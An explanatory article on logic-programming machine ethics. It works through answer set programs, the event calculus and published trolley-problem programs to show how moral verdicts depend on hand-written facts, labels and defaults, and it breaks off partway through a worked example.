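# Hand-written commonsense facts and small test stories in logic-programming machine ethics

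## What a logic-programming ethics system is made of, and who writes each part

Machine ethics is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to build programs able to judge whether an act is morally acceptable. One branch, active since the mid-2000s, uses logic programming. A researcher writes a moral principle as a few logical rules, then writes a short story, such as a runaway trolley or a choice between two treatments, as a list of statements. Software works out what follows from the two together. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) survey this branch in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* and give transparency as its main attraction, because people can read the rules and trace any verdict they doubt to the lines that produced it.

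The researcher writes a moral principle and, by hand, the commonsense facts needed to apply it, which are often longer than the principle. To reach a verdict about a trolley case from "Do not cause harm", a program also needs to be told which acts are open to the agent, what those acts cause, and which outcomes are harms. Most of these facts are too obvious to say to another person, but the verdict depends on them as much as on the principle. A very small program can show how.

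### Six lines about a bath

A carer runs a bath for someone and leaves the room with the tap on. The program below judges what the carer did. It is written in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which a program called a solver computes the sets of statements that the facts and rules together support.

```
act(leave_tap_on).
act(turn_tap_off).
causes(leave_tap_on, overflow).
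harm(scald).
impermissible(A) :- act(A), causes(A, E), harm(E).
permissible(A) :- act(A), not impermissible(A).
```

The top four lines are facts. The other two are rules, in which ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for anything. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), in *Answer Set Programming*, define a fact as a rule with nothing after the "if". In English, the rules are that an act is impermissible if it causes something that is a harm, and that any act that is not impermissible is permissible. The programmer has thought about scalding and written it down as a harm.

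These systems depend on the word "not", which here means negation as failure. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) gives the usual informal reading, that "not b" is true exactly when b cannot be derived. Some people call this the closed world assumption, since it treats the file as a complete account of the world.

Without "not", the solver can start from the facts, add whatever the rules generate, and stop when nothing new appears. With "not", a rule may apply only because other rules fail to generate something, so the solver needs a way to determine what they fail to generate. Lifschitz, whose 1988 paper with Michael Gelfond became the standard reference, explains the solution in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* using the philosopher Kit Fine's idea of a hypothesis that verifies itself. The method starts with a guess at the complete set of true statements. It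 deletes every rule containing "not X" where X is in the guess, then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, since the guess satisfies them. It then applies those rules, starting from the facts. If the result is exactly the guess, the guess is an answer set.

In the bath example, one guess is that the four facts are true and both acts are permissible. This guess contains no "impermissible" statement, so the "not" condition is removed and the last rule makes every act permissible. The rule for impermissibility generates nothing, because the only listed harm is scalding and no act causes it. The result matches the guess. A second guess is that leaving the tap on is impermissible. This removes the last rule for that act, and no other rule generates the impermissibility, so the guess contains an unsupported statement and fails. The program has one answer set, in which the carer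 may leave the tap on.

Then somebody adds a seventh line, `harm(overflow).` The rule for impermissibility now applies to leaving the tap on and the rule for permissibility no longer does, so the verdict reverses even though the moral rules are unchanged. The first version contained no judgement about whether an overflowing bath is harmful, and under negation as failure the program treated that missing judgement as permission.

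ASP can record explicitly that something is false. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems* (2025) distinguishes this classical negation, written "-", from default negation, written "not". The line `-harm(overflow).` would record that somebody had considered the overflow and found it harmless. But adding that line to the six would not change the verdict, so a reader who sees only that the action is permitted cannot tell whether somebody judged the overflow harmless or overlooked it.

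A more cautious author could turn the default round and make an act impermissible if it causes anything *not* on a list of harmless effects:

```
impermissible(A) :- act(A), causes(A, E), not harmless(E).
```

With the original four facts, this rule forbids leaving the tap on. But if the author adds that turning the tap off causes a click, and forgets to list the click as harmless, the program also forbids turning the tap off. The rule also covers only effects that somebody has written down. If the author deletes the line about the overflow, the cautious program permits leaving the tap on, just as the first one did.

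### Rules with exceptions

In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already followed, a property called monotonicity. ASP is nonmonotonic, a term Eiter and colleagues use to mean that new beliefs may invalidate conclusions drawn earlier for lack of complete knowledge.

Researchers in machine ethics chose nonmonotonic logic because moral rules, as most people use them, have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, compare this with the textbook example of assuming that a bird can fly until we learn that it is a penguin. Likewise, we may judge a theft wrong and then change our minds on learning that the thief had no alternative. A classical rule against theft would have to either hold without exception or list every exception, while a nonmonotonic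 rule can state the general case and leave the exceptions to later lines. An early example is Ganascia (2007), *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, which gives ASP programs for three philosophical positions on whether one may lie to a murderer. The premise that moral rules have exceptions is itself an ethical position, and Kant, one of the philosophers whose views Ganascia modelled, rejected it for lying.

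Ganascia acknowledged that his programs presuppose adequate knowledge of the world, which the predicate *consequence* needs to represent physical causation. They also presuppose a ranking of outcomes, expressed by the predicate *worse*. He wrote that this ranking depends on the agent's culture, social environment or personal commitment, and he assumed that someone had already specified it.

In these programs, "not" lets an exception override a general rule, which is why ethicists wanted it. It also makes the program assume that an exception is absent if no line states it. An author who wants rules with exceptions has to accept some version of this assumption.

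### Adding time

The six-line program does not represent time. It simply lists an overflow as an effect of leaving the tap on, and nothing in it connects the tap with the plug or the water level. For stories in which the order of events matters, researchers add the event calculus, a set of logical rules that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained* describes it as machinery that infers "what's true when" from "what happens when" and "what actions do". A fact that can change over time, such as "the tap is on", is called a fluent.

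The "what happens when" part is the narrative, which here means only the initial situation and the events of one story, as somebody has written them into the program. If the English story mentions a bath mat but the author writes no line for it, the narrative has no bath mat. The "what actions do" part consists of domain axioms, which are hand-written statements of what events require and what they cause. These axioms can be reused in other stories about baths.

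Dialects of the event calculus differ in their vocabulary. Berreby and colleagues use a simple one with whole-number time points. These are its basic predicates:

| Predicate | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| initially(F) | fluent F is true at time 0 | the author |
| effect(E, F) | event E makes F true; neg(F) in place of F means that E makes F false | the author |
| precondition(F, E) | E cannot happen unless F holds | the author |
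| occurs(E, T) | E happens at time T | the author lists the agent's possible acts; the solver derives events that happen by themselves |
| holds(F, T) | F is true at time T | the solver |

In this vocabulary the bath looks as follows. The predicate *automatic* marks events that happen by themselves as soon as their preconditions hold.

```
initially(tap_on).            initially(plug_in).
automatic(fill).              automatic(overflow).
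precondition(tap_on, fill).   precondition(plug_in, fill).
precondition(neg(bath_full), fill).
effect(fill, bath_full).
precondition(tap_on, overflow).
precondition(bath_full, overflow).
effect(overflow, floor_wet).
effect(turn_off, neg(tap_on)).
```

If the carer does nothing, the bath fills at time 0 because the tap is on, the plug is in and the bath is not yet full. At time 1 the bath is full and the tap is still on, so it overflows, and the floor is wet from time 2. If the carer turns the tap off at time 0, the bath still fills during that first step. But the overflow requires the tap to be on at time 1, so the floor stays dry.

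The solver combines these lines with three general rules, each of which contains a "not". A fluent that holds now still holds at the next moment if no event ends it. (Berreby and colleagues exempt fluents that last only one moment.) If the solver cannot derive that a fluent holds, the fluent's negation is true, which is why the bath starts out empty although no line specifies this. An event is possible if none of its listed preconditions is missing, so an event without listed preconditions is always possible.

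### The frame problem and the qualification problem

The rule that fluents persist addresses the frame problem, which is how to describe the effects of actions in logic without also listing everything the actions leave unchanged. Shanahan illustrates it with a stock example, the Yale shooting scenario, in which someone loads a gun, sneezes, and shoots. The victim should die, but this does not follow in classical logic alone, because the premises don't rule out that the sneeze unloaded the gun.

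One could add a line for every such non-effect. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that with M actions and N properties this takes almost M times N lines. The bath has three events and four fluents, which makes twelve pairs, and only three are effects. The other nine would each need a line, such as one stating that turning off the tap does not pull the plug. A modest model of a hospital ward, with a hundred events and two hundred fluents, would need nearly twenty thousand such lines.

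The persistence rule replaces all of them. The encyclopedia entry judges the technical problem more or less solved, and it causes no trouble in the programs that machine-ethics researchers write. Shanahan states that the solution rests on two default assumptions, that actions have no unexpected effects and that no unexpected events occur. In practice, an effect or event is "unexpected" if the programmer did not write it down. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and must update the cup's location. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the program will record its new location only if it has a line connecting spoons to cups.

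The qualification problem concerns the conditions for an action's success. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980), one of the founding papers on nonmonotonic reasoning, gives the example of crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other. One can keep adding requirements until the rule is nearly impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy's remedy was to state that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then assume that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. He acknowledged that this assumption is correct only if whoever makes it has taken all the relevant facts into account.

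The bath example also leaves out facts that could change the outcome. Many baths have an overflow drain below the rim, the plug may not seal, or a second carer may walk in. The domain axioms above mention none of this, so the program predicts a wet floor as certain. Such omissions can skew a moral verdict in either direction. The program may classify a harmful act as harmless if the author forgets an effect, and it classifies a harmless act as wrong if the author forgets a drain. It also treats turning the tap off as certain to succeed, even if the tap has seized, because the axioms list no precondition for that act.

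McCarthy's distinction between puzzles and real situations applies to every test story in machine ethics. In his example, someone hears the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a two-seat boat, and suggests that they walk upstream to a bridge. The puzzle never says there is no bridge, but the suggestion is cheating because, by convention, nothing exists in a puzzle beyond what the text mentions or implies. At a real river, the absence of a bridge is a guess worth checking. Trolley problems follow the puzzle convention, but a carer in a bathroom faces a real situation, and testing a program only on puzzles gives little evidence about how well its defaults would work there.

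### Six kinds of hand-written input

The ethical rules are the part of such a program that states a moral principle and that its author means to reuse from story to story. Someone also has to write or decide six other things.

1. The available acts. The carer can leave the tap on or turn it off. Nobody listed pulling the plug, so the program can neither recommend it nor forbid it.

2. The initial situation and the events, which together make up the narrative. Delete `initially(plug_in).` and the bath never fills, the floor stays dry, and the case against leaving the tap on disappears.

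3. Effects and preconditions, that is, the domain axioms. These carry most of the ordinary knowledge about baths, and the frame and qualification problems both concern how far an author can leave them incomplete.

4. The choice and naming of predicates. The solver attaches no meaning to names and only matches them. An author who writes `harm(flood).` in a program that elsewhere uses `overflow` has written a perfectly sensible line with no effect on the verdict. The choice matters at a deeper level too. In the six-line program the overflow is something that an act causes, while in the longer one it is an event that makes the floor wet, and the author now has to decide whether the event or the wet floor is the harm. Even the persistence rule depends on this choice. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists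 while his fridge is switched on. Given that predicate, flicking one switch changes an astronomical number of facts, and "most things stay as they are" stops being a sensible default.

5. Valuations, aims and weights: hand-written statements of which rights, values and goals apply and how much each counts. `harm(overflow).` is a valuation, and so is Ganascia's *worse*. A fuller bath program would need more of them. If the carer left the room because another patient had fallen, somebody has to state how a wet floor compares with a person on the ground.

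6. What silence means. Someone decides whether an effect that no line classifies counts as harmless or as suspect, and whether an unmentioned fluent is false or merely unknown. This decision is easy to miss because it seldom has a line to itself. It sits in the position of a "not" inside a rule, as in the two versions of the rule for impermissibility above, so an author can settle it while seeming only to write down a principle.

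The boundaries between these parts are not always sharp. Calling an effect "overflow" suggests damage in a way that "water level above rim" does not, and that difference could count as a matter of naming or of valuation. To read a program, it is enough to ask who wrote each line and on what grounds.

### Changing one fact

A one-fact change tests whether a verdict depends on a given hand-written statement. The tester changes only that statement, leaves the ethical rules alone, and reruns the program to see whether the verdict changes. Examples include adding `harm(overflow).` to the six lines and deleting `initially(plug_in).` from the longer program. Ganascia made such a change in 2007, when he added one line ranking a lie as better than a murder and found that it removed every answer set in which the speaker tells the truth.

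The test requires a program whose ethical rules can be distinguished from the rest of the program. Some authors, including Berreby and colleagues, separate the two by design. In other programs, the reader has to decide which rules are ethical, and that decision may be disputable.

If changing one statement changes the verdict, the verdict depended on that statement, given the rest of the program. But a verdict can stay the same under every one-fact change and still depend entirely on hand-written input. Suppose leaving the tap on causes both an overflow and a scald, and the program lists both as harms. Deleting either valuation leaves the act impermissible because the other still supports the verdict, but deleting both makes the act permissible.

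A changed verdict does not show that the statement was wrong or that the program is bad. An overflowing bath is a harm, and a program that forbids leaving the tap on for that reason gives the right answer for the right reason. Every argument about a particular act needs factual premises, and a moral rule whose verdicts never varied with the facts would be useless. For example, a judge may acquit a defendant on learning that the white powder was flour, and this does not show that the law is arbitrary.

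Whether a verdict should depend on a hand-written line depends on what kind of statement the line makes. If two careful people describing the same bathroom would both write that the plug is in, the verdict can depend on that line without concern. But they might disagree about whether a wet floor counts as a harm, and then whoever writes that line decides something that the moral rule appears to decide. The clearest problem is a line such as `wrongful(leave_tap_on).`, which already contains the verdict but has the same form as `act(leave_tap_on).` and can sit next to it among the facts.

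## The 2007 trolley program in which intentional killing is written into the facts

The 2007 trolley program in Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* comes close to stating a moral verdict as a fact, as the line `wrongful(leave_tap_on).` does. Its rules for what happens in the story also state whether a killing is intentional, and the moral principle then forbids any killing labelled intentional.

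### The switch and the footbridge

Two stories recur throughout this literature. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time and will die if a bystander does nothing. In the switch story, the bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge story, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a heavy man and can save the five only by shoving him into the trolley's path. The collision will stop the trolley and kill him.

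The philosopher Philippa Foot formulated the trolley problem in 1967. Most people in later studies thought it permissible to throw the switch and wrong to shove the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. The Doctrine of Double Effect offers an explanation. As Berreby and colleagues state it, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if the act itself is good or morally neutral, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, the agent intends only the good effect, and the good is at least as great as the bad. Throwing the switch meets these conditions because the five are safe once the trolley leaves the main track, whether or not anybody is on the other one. Shoving the man does not, because the five are saved only if the trolley hits him.

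### The program, rule by rule

Pereira and Saptawijaya used ACORDA, a logic-programming system that supposes each available act in turn and derives what would follow. In its notation "<-" means "if". The lines for doing nothing are the same in every story (the comments after "%" are explanations, not part of the program):

```
expect(watching).                       % doing nothing is an option
train_straight <- consider(watching).   % the trolley then runs straight on
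end(die(5)) <- train_straight.          % and the story ends with five dead
```

A general rule puts every expected act under consideration unless some line gives an expectation to the contrary, which is another use of negation as failure. The switch story adds a man on the side track and a second act:

```
side_track(john).   human(john).
expect(throwing_switch).
redirect_train <- consider(throwing_switch).
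% anyone on the side track dies:
kill(1) <- human(X), side_track(X), redirect_train.
% the ending: five saved, N killed without intent
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- redirect_train, kill(N).
```

The label `ni_kill` marks a killing as not intentional. Nothing earlier in the program concerns intention, so the label rests on the authors' own reading of the story. The footbridge story has a longer chain of causes:

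```
stand_near(john).   human(john).   heavy(john).
expect(shove(X)) <- stand_near(X).
on_track(X) <- consider(shove(X)).
% only something heavy stops the trolley:
stop_train(X) <- on_track(X), heavy(X).
kill(1) <- human(X), on_track(X).
% the ending: five saved, N killed intentionally
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

A companion to the last rule uses `ni_kill` when the thing that stops the trolley is an inanimate object.

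The ethical rules come next. ACORDA discards any option from which it can derive `falsum`, its symbol for a contradiction.

```
intentional_killing <- end(save_men, i_kill(Y)).
falsum <- intentional_killing.
falsum <- not observed_end.
```

Together, the rules about intentional killing discard every option whose ending is labeled `i_kill`. The rule about `observed_end` discards every option for which the program derives no ending, so that there is an outcome to compare for each act. The remaining options count as permissible.

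A preference procedure called `select` then looks for the greater good among the acts that pass the constraints. It drops watching if another option saves the five with fewer unintentional deaths, and it drops the rescue if the rescue causes at least as many deaths as watching. In the switch story, both acts pass the constraints, `select` compares five deaths with one, and the program throws the switch. In the footbridge story, the constraint rules out the shove before `select` compares deaths, so watching is the only option left.

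The 2007 paper models six trolley stories, some in more than one variant. In one variant, a heavy rock is on the bridge beside the man, and the program chooses to shove the rock. The paper reports that every result agreed with the judgement most people gave in laboratory studies. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the authors knew the popular judgements before they wrote the facts and defined an appropriate decision as one that matched those judgements.

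### Relabelling a death and removing a man's weight

The table below shows the results of changing one fact at a time in these programs, worked out by hand from the printed rules. The footbridge rows assume that the man is the only thing on the bridge to shove.

| Story | Change | Acts left after the constraints | Act preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | none | throw, watch | throw |
| Switch | `ni_kill` becomes `i_kill` | watch | watch |
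| Footbridge | none | watch | watch |
| Footbridge | `i_kill` becomes `ni_kill` in the rule for people | shove, watch | shove |
| Footbridge | delete `heavy(john)` | watch | watch |
| Footbridge | delete `heavy(john)` and add an ending with six deaths | shove, watch | neither over the other |

Swapping the labels reverses both verdicts, even though the trolley, the people, the number of deaths and the ethical rules stay the same. The constraint now forbids throwing the switch but allows the shove, which is then preferred because it results in one death instead of five.

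Without `heavy(john)`, John still lands on the track if the bystander shoves him, and the program still derives `kill(1)`. But he no longer stops the trolley, so the program does not derive the ending labelled `i_kill`, and the constraint against intentional killing does not apply. The program derives no other ending for the shove either. The rule that concludes that five people die applies only if the bystander watches, and the program has no rule for a trolley that runs over John and continues. The constraint about missing endings therefore removes the shove, leaving watching as the only option for `select` to keep.

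The program still gives an acceptable answer, but for a poor reason. Shoving a light man is wrong because it kills him and saves nobody, whereas the program rejects the act because its outcome is missing from the file. Suppose a conscientious author supplies the outcome:

```
end(die(6)) <- human(X), on_track(X), not stop_train(X).
```

With the added line, which is true, both acts have endings, and neither involves an intentional killing. `select` should prefer five deaths to six, but its clauses only compare an ending in which people die with one in which the five survive, never two endings in which people die. The program therefore keeps both acts, including shoving John to a pointless death, which is a worse verdict than it gave without the line.

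### Whether the program is told the answer

Berreby and colleagues reprinted parts of the program in 2015 and objected that the program is "told" whether an outcome fits the ethical rule. They argued that it therefore leaves out the reasoning that matters, which is about what makes a killing intentional. They also objected that the link between an act and its consequences is stated instead of inferred, and that each new case needs a new program. In their view, nothing in the conditions `human(X)`, `stop_train(X)` and `kill(N)` indicates intent, and a programmer could label the killing intentional or not.

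The relabelled programs support the objection about intent, most clearly in the switch story, where the unintentional label follows directly from diverting the trolley and killing someone. The objection about causes is slightly too strong, because the footbridge program does infer that a heavy man on the track stops the trolley, and removing his weight breaks that inference. But the program does not connect the trolley's failure to stop with the deaths of the five.

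Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009), a longer version of the paper, contains the code for all six stories, which provides a partial defence. Most of the stories use the same pair of rules, with small changes, to label a killing by whether a person or an object stops the trolley. In one story, a man stands on the side track in front of a heavy rock. The trolley kills him, but the rock slows it down, so the program derives `ni_kill` and permits throwing the switch, as most people do. The programmers did not have to choose the label separately for this story. The rules express a rough theory of intention, on which a killing is intentional if a human body stops the trolley.

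Even here, the verdict depends on which facts the program leaves out. In the story, the man is on the side track, but the program records only that he is in front of the rock. If someone added `on_side(jack)`, which is true, and `heavy(jack)`, which may well be, the program would derive an intentional killing and forbid throwing the switch.

The authors agree that they modelled each case separately, but point out that some variants require changes only to the facts. In at least one variant, however, they also changed the ethical part. In that variant, the program has to consider both the possibility that a man is on the bridge and the possibility that a rock is there instead. The general `select` would compare watching when the man is there with shoving the rock when the rock is there, and would discard watching even where the only thing to shove is a man. They replaced it with a version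 that drops any outcome in which people die and a rock is nearby. Because this preference mentions a rock, it cannot be a general principle about the greater good.

How damaging this is depends on the program's purpose. Pereira and Saptawijaya called it a preliminary attempt. *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, a later chapter by Saptawijaya and Pereira, explains that they wanted to show that logic programming can express moral viewpoints and reproduce the results argued for in the literature, not to defend those viewpoints or resolve the dilemmas. The 2007 program does that, and a reader can see exactly where each verdict comes from. It contributes much less to their stated long-term goal of a general framework for modelling morality.

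### What a predicate name adds

Readers may see the name `intentional_killing` and credit the program with a concept of intention. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized this kind of naming three decades earlier, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). For example, he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" begs the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself", in a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces. He proposed calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, quotes the same advice as a test for disciplined programmers, who should put meaningless symbols in key places and check whether they still admire the system.

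With the names about intention replaced, the central lines of the footbridge program become:

```
end(save_men, g1(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
g2 <- end(save_men, g1(Y)).
falsum <- g2.
```

The solver returns the same acts after the renaming, since it only matches names. The renamed program still forbids saving the five by stopping the trolley with a person who dies. That is a real restriction and it fits the footbridge story, but it includes no agent with a plan or a purpose. Renaming leaves even less meaning in the switch program, where the replacement for `ni_kill` is just a tag on the act of diverting the trolley.

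### Replacing the label with a counterfactual

Pereira and Saptawijaya later removed the intentional-killing label. Their paper *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* tests whether a harm is a means or a side effect by checking whether the goal would have succeeded without it. If not, the harm was a means and the act is impermissible; otherwise, the harm was a side effect.

The procedure has three steps, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals. The program first finds assumptions that explain what actually happened, such as that the agent diverted the trolley, and holds them fixed. It then makes the harm false by blocking the rules that would produce it. Finally, it recomputes the consequences and checks whether the goal still holds.

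Saptawijaya and Pereira apply the test to a side track that loops back towards the five. Diverting the trolley helps only if something stops it, and a heavy man is standing in the way. The day is foggy, and the agent believes the track is straight. The program counts the five as saved if the trolley runs onto a straight side track, or if the side track is a loop and the trolley hits something heavy enough to stop it. Two other rules make the track straight if the program contains the fact `foggy`, and a loop if it does not.

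With `foggy` in the program, the five would have survived even if the trolley had missed the man, so hitting him is a side effect and the act is permissible. When it is not foggy, the program treats the track as a loop. The five would then have died without the collision, so the same act is impermissible under the Doctrine of Double Effect. This time the weather fact reverses the verdict for a reason relevant to the doctrine, because it changes whether the agent's plan, as the agent sees it, depends on hitting the man.

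This improves considerably on `i_kill`, because the program now uses an account of causes to work out whether the harm is a means. Someone still has to write that account, including the shape of the track, the man's weight and the odd-looking rule that fog makes a track straight, which makes sense only as a description of what the agent believes. Someone also has to supply the goal of saving the five and the judgement that hitting the man is the morally wrong effect to ask about.

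The choice of which event to test can determine whether the program permits diverting the trolley onto the loop. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that anyone the trolley hits dies, and then tests the man's death instead of the collision. When the death is blocked, the trolley still hits the man, his body still stops it, and the five survive. The program therefore treats his death as a side effect and permits the diversion.

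A second heavy man on the loop has a similar effect. If the trolley had missed either man, the other would have stopped it, so the test classifies each collision as a side effect when applied to one at a time. It gives the opposite answer if the author supposes that the trolley missed both.

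## The 2015 trolley program that separates facts from ethics

The program that Berreby and colleagues published in 2015 has two layers. One is what they call an "entirely ethics-free model of the world", which covers the track, the people and the train. The other is a set of ethical rules that apply the Doctrine of Double Effect to the model's predictions. Berreby and colleagues wanted to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program, so it contains no label like `i_kill`, and the solver has to derive from causes and effects whether a death is a means to saving the five.

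*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* extended the design to other ethical theories in 2017. A French journal version, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques*, describes the parts that model actions and causes as giving an entirely non-ethical understanding of the world. A reader can check this claim, because if it is true, the author of the world model should not need to know the ethical rules, and two accurate descriptions of the same scene should lead to the same verdict.

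### The track, the people and the train

One description serves both trolley stories, because the agent can either throw the switch or push an onlooker off the bridge. Each track consists of numbered sections. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, five workmen are on section 4, and one person is walking along section 3 of the side track. Berreby and colleagues chose the sections arbitrarily. In the notation of the bath example, with G for a group of people, B for a section of either track and N for a number, the world model looks like this:

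```
% initial positions and group sizes
initially(alive(G)).
initially(on(train, main(0))).
initially(on(group1, main(4))).   nb_persons(group1, 5).
initially(on(group2, side(3))).   nb_persons(group2, 1).
initially(on(group3, bridge)).    nb_persons(group3, 1).
```

% the two acts
precondition(on(G, bridge), push(G, B)).
effect(push(G, B), on(G, B)).
precondition(on(train, main(0)), switch).
effect(switch, neg(on(train, main(0)))).
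effect(switch, on(train, side(0))).

% events that happen by themselves
precondition(on(train, B), run(train, B)).
effect(run(train, side(N)), on(train, side(N+1))).
effect(run(train, main(N)), on(train, main(N+1))).
precondition(on(train, B), crash(G, B)).
precondition(on(G, B), crash(G, B)).
effect(crash(G, B), neg(alive(G))).
effect(crash(G, B), neg(on(train, B))).
priority(crash(G, B), run(train, B)).
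```

The last line means that if the train could either crash on a section or continue from it, it crashes. Another line, not shown here, makes the train's position last for only one time step, so the train has a position only if an event has just put it there. Counting that line, the paper prints 22 statements about the world and nine ethical rules.

Suppose the agent pushes the onlooker onto section 2 at time 0. The train runs to section 1, then reaches section 2 at time 2 and crashes into him. He dies, the train leaves the track, and the five survive. If the agent throws the switch instead, the five also survive, but the train runs along the side track, reaches section 3 at time 4 and kills the person walking there.

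### From a crash to a verdict

The ethical layer, not the world model, marks a death as bad. It does this with a list of rights, such as being alive, which the program represents as fluents. An event is undesirable if one of its direct effects ends a right, desirable if one of its direct effects makes a right true, and otherwise indifferent. No event in the trolley domain brings anyone to life, so none is desirable, and an agent can do good only by preventing something undesirable.

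The rules must therefore connect an act with what it causes and prevents. One event is a *consequence* of another if a chain of effects and preconditions links them in the history that took place. Pushing the onlooker puts him on section 2, and a crash there requires someone to be on the section. The crash happens, so it is a consequence of the push.

One event *prevents* another if the first ends something the second needs, either directly or further along the chain, everything else the second needs is in place, and the second never happens. The crash on section 2, which kills the onlooker, removes the train from that section. The train would otherwise have run to section 4, where the five are, so this crash prevents the one that would have killed them.

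These are the rules that decide the trolley case, with the time arguments left out:

```
undesirable(E) :- effect(E, neg(R)).   % R is any right on the list
desirable(E)   :- effect(E, R).
indifferent(E) :- not desirable(E), not undesirable(E).

% the act must not be bad in itself
impermissible(A) :- not desirable(A), not indifferent(A).

% the act must not prevent one harm by means of another
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A, E1), prevents(E1, E2),
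                    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).

% the harm it causes must not exceed the harm it prevents
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A, E1), prevents(A, E2),
                    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2),
                    weight(E1, N1), weight(E2, N2), N1 > N2.
```

The weight of a crash is the number of people in the group it hits. Berreby and colleagues print four versions of the means rule, one for each combination of causing and preventing. They print the proportion rule only for an act that causes both a good and a bad event, and note that it needs three more versions. The trolley case requires one of those three, and the last rule above is a reconstruction of it from their description.

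Pushing violates the rule about means because it leads to one undesirable crash that prevents another. Throwing the switch also leads to an undesirable crash, but that crash prevents nothing of moral weight, because the switch has already taken the train off the main track. Throwing the switch satisfies the rule about proportion because it causes a crash of weight 1 and prevents one of weight 5.

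Two more lines turn these judgements into a choice. The first makes the agent perform exactly one of the two acts at time 0, and the second discards any history that contains an impermissible act. The program then has one answer set, in which the agent throws the switch. With the second line disabled, Berreby and colleagues could also print the history in which the agent pushes, along with the solver's result that the push is impermissible.

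The solver derives both predicates from the links within a single history, without rerunning the story to see what would have happened otherwise. This avoids a difficulty in Pereira and Saptawijaya's later counterfactual test, which no longer counts a collision as a means if a second heavy man is ready to stop the trolley. In this program, with another man on section 3 of the main track, the crash on section 2 still keeps the train from reaching section 4, so the program still forbids the push. It also still derives that the crash prevented five deaths, which is not quite right, because the man on section 3 would have stopped the train anyway.

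The Doctrine of Double Effect has separate conditions about means and intention. Berreby and colleagues merge them on the ground that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it. Using an event as a means plausibly implies intending it, since someone who uses a collision to stop a train can hardly claim not to intend the collision. The reverse is less plausible. A bystander might throw the switch to kill the man on the side track, whom he has always hated. The doctrine condemns this act, but the program permits it, because the death is not a means to saving anyone and the program cannot record what the agent wants. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they need to explore ways of expressing intention.

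In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead formalized the doctrine in a richer logic, which has its own operator for using one effect as a means to another. They tested it on trolley problems that they also wrote in the event calculus. They expect the richer logic to be less efficient, because no general procedure can decide every question in it.

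### Four changes to the program

The table below shows the effect of changing one part of the program at a time while keeping the doctrine's rules fixed. The results were derived by hand from the printed axioms, not with a solver. The derivations correct small errors in the printed names, use the reconstructed rule about proportion, and assume one more priority between events, which the paper omits but its published answer set requires.

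| Change | Push | Switch | Acts in the answer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | impermissible, as a means | permissible | switch |
| put one person on the main track and five on the side track | impermissible, as a means | impermissible, out of proportion | no answer set |
| delete the effect that a crash removes the train | permissible | permissible | push; switch |
| state that pushing violates a right | impermissible, in itself and as a means | permissible | switch |
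| add waiting to the list of acts | impermissible, as a means | permissible | switch; wait |

#### Reversing the head counts

With one person on the main track and five on the side track, throwing the switch kills five to save one. Berreby and colleagues report that the act then becomes impermissible, as it should. The verdict changes with the number of people on each track, while the ethical rules stay the same.

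The paper does not mention that the program as a whole now has no answer set. Pushing the onlooker still uses his death as a means, so the program forbids that as well as throwing the switch, yet it requires the agent to choose one of the two. A sensible bystander would do neither, but the program does not include that option.

#### Deleting the train's removal

The world model has two lines that stop the train after a crash. One makes the crash remove the train from its section, and the other gives crashing priority over running on. The first line is redundant as a description of events. Without it, the train still reaches section 2 at time 2 and crashes into the onlooker, and the priority still keeps it from running on. The train's position lasts for only one time step, so by time 3 it is off the track either way. The history after the push therefore contains the same events and the same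 fluents at every moment.

The verdict still changes. The solver derives *prevents* only when an event ends something that a later event needs, and the crash now ends only the onlooker's life, which no later event needs. The program therefore no longer derives that his death saved the five, so the rule about means no longer applies and pushing him becomes permissible.

The reason for this permission is also poor. According to the program, the push now has a bad effect and no good one, and the rules about means and proportion apply only to acts that have both. This is a limit of scope, since the Doctrine of Double Effect is about such mixed acts, and another principle could cover the rest. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, list a ban on purely detrimental acts among the principles that Berreby and colleagues formalized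 in 2017. In the 2015 program, however, an author who overlooks a good effect can turn a forbidden killing into a permitted one.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that the world model is free of ethics. Two people could agree about everything that happened in the crash and still write it down in these two ways. Their programs would contain the same events but give different answers about whether the agent may kill the onlooker. A programmer would see that the line about removing the train matters only if they knew that an ethical rule would later check for a means.

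#### Making the push wrong in itself

Suppose the list of rights includes a right not to be manhandled, and someone adds the following line:

```
effect(push(G, B), neg(unmolested(G))).
```

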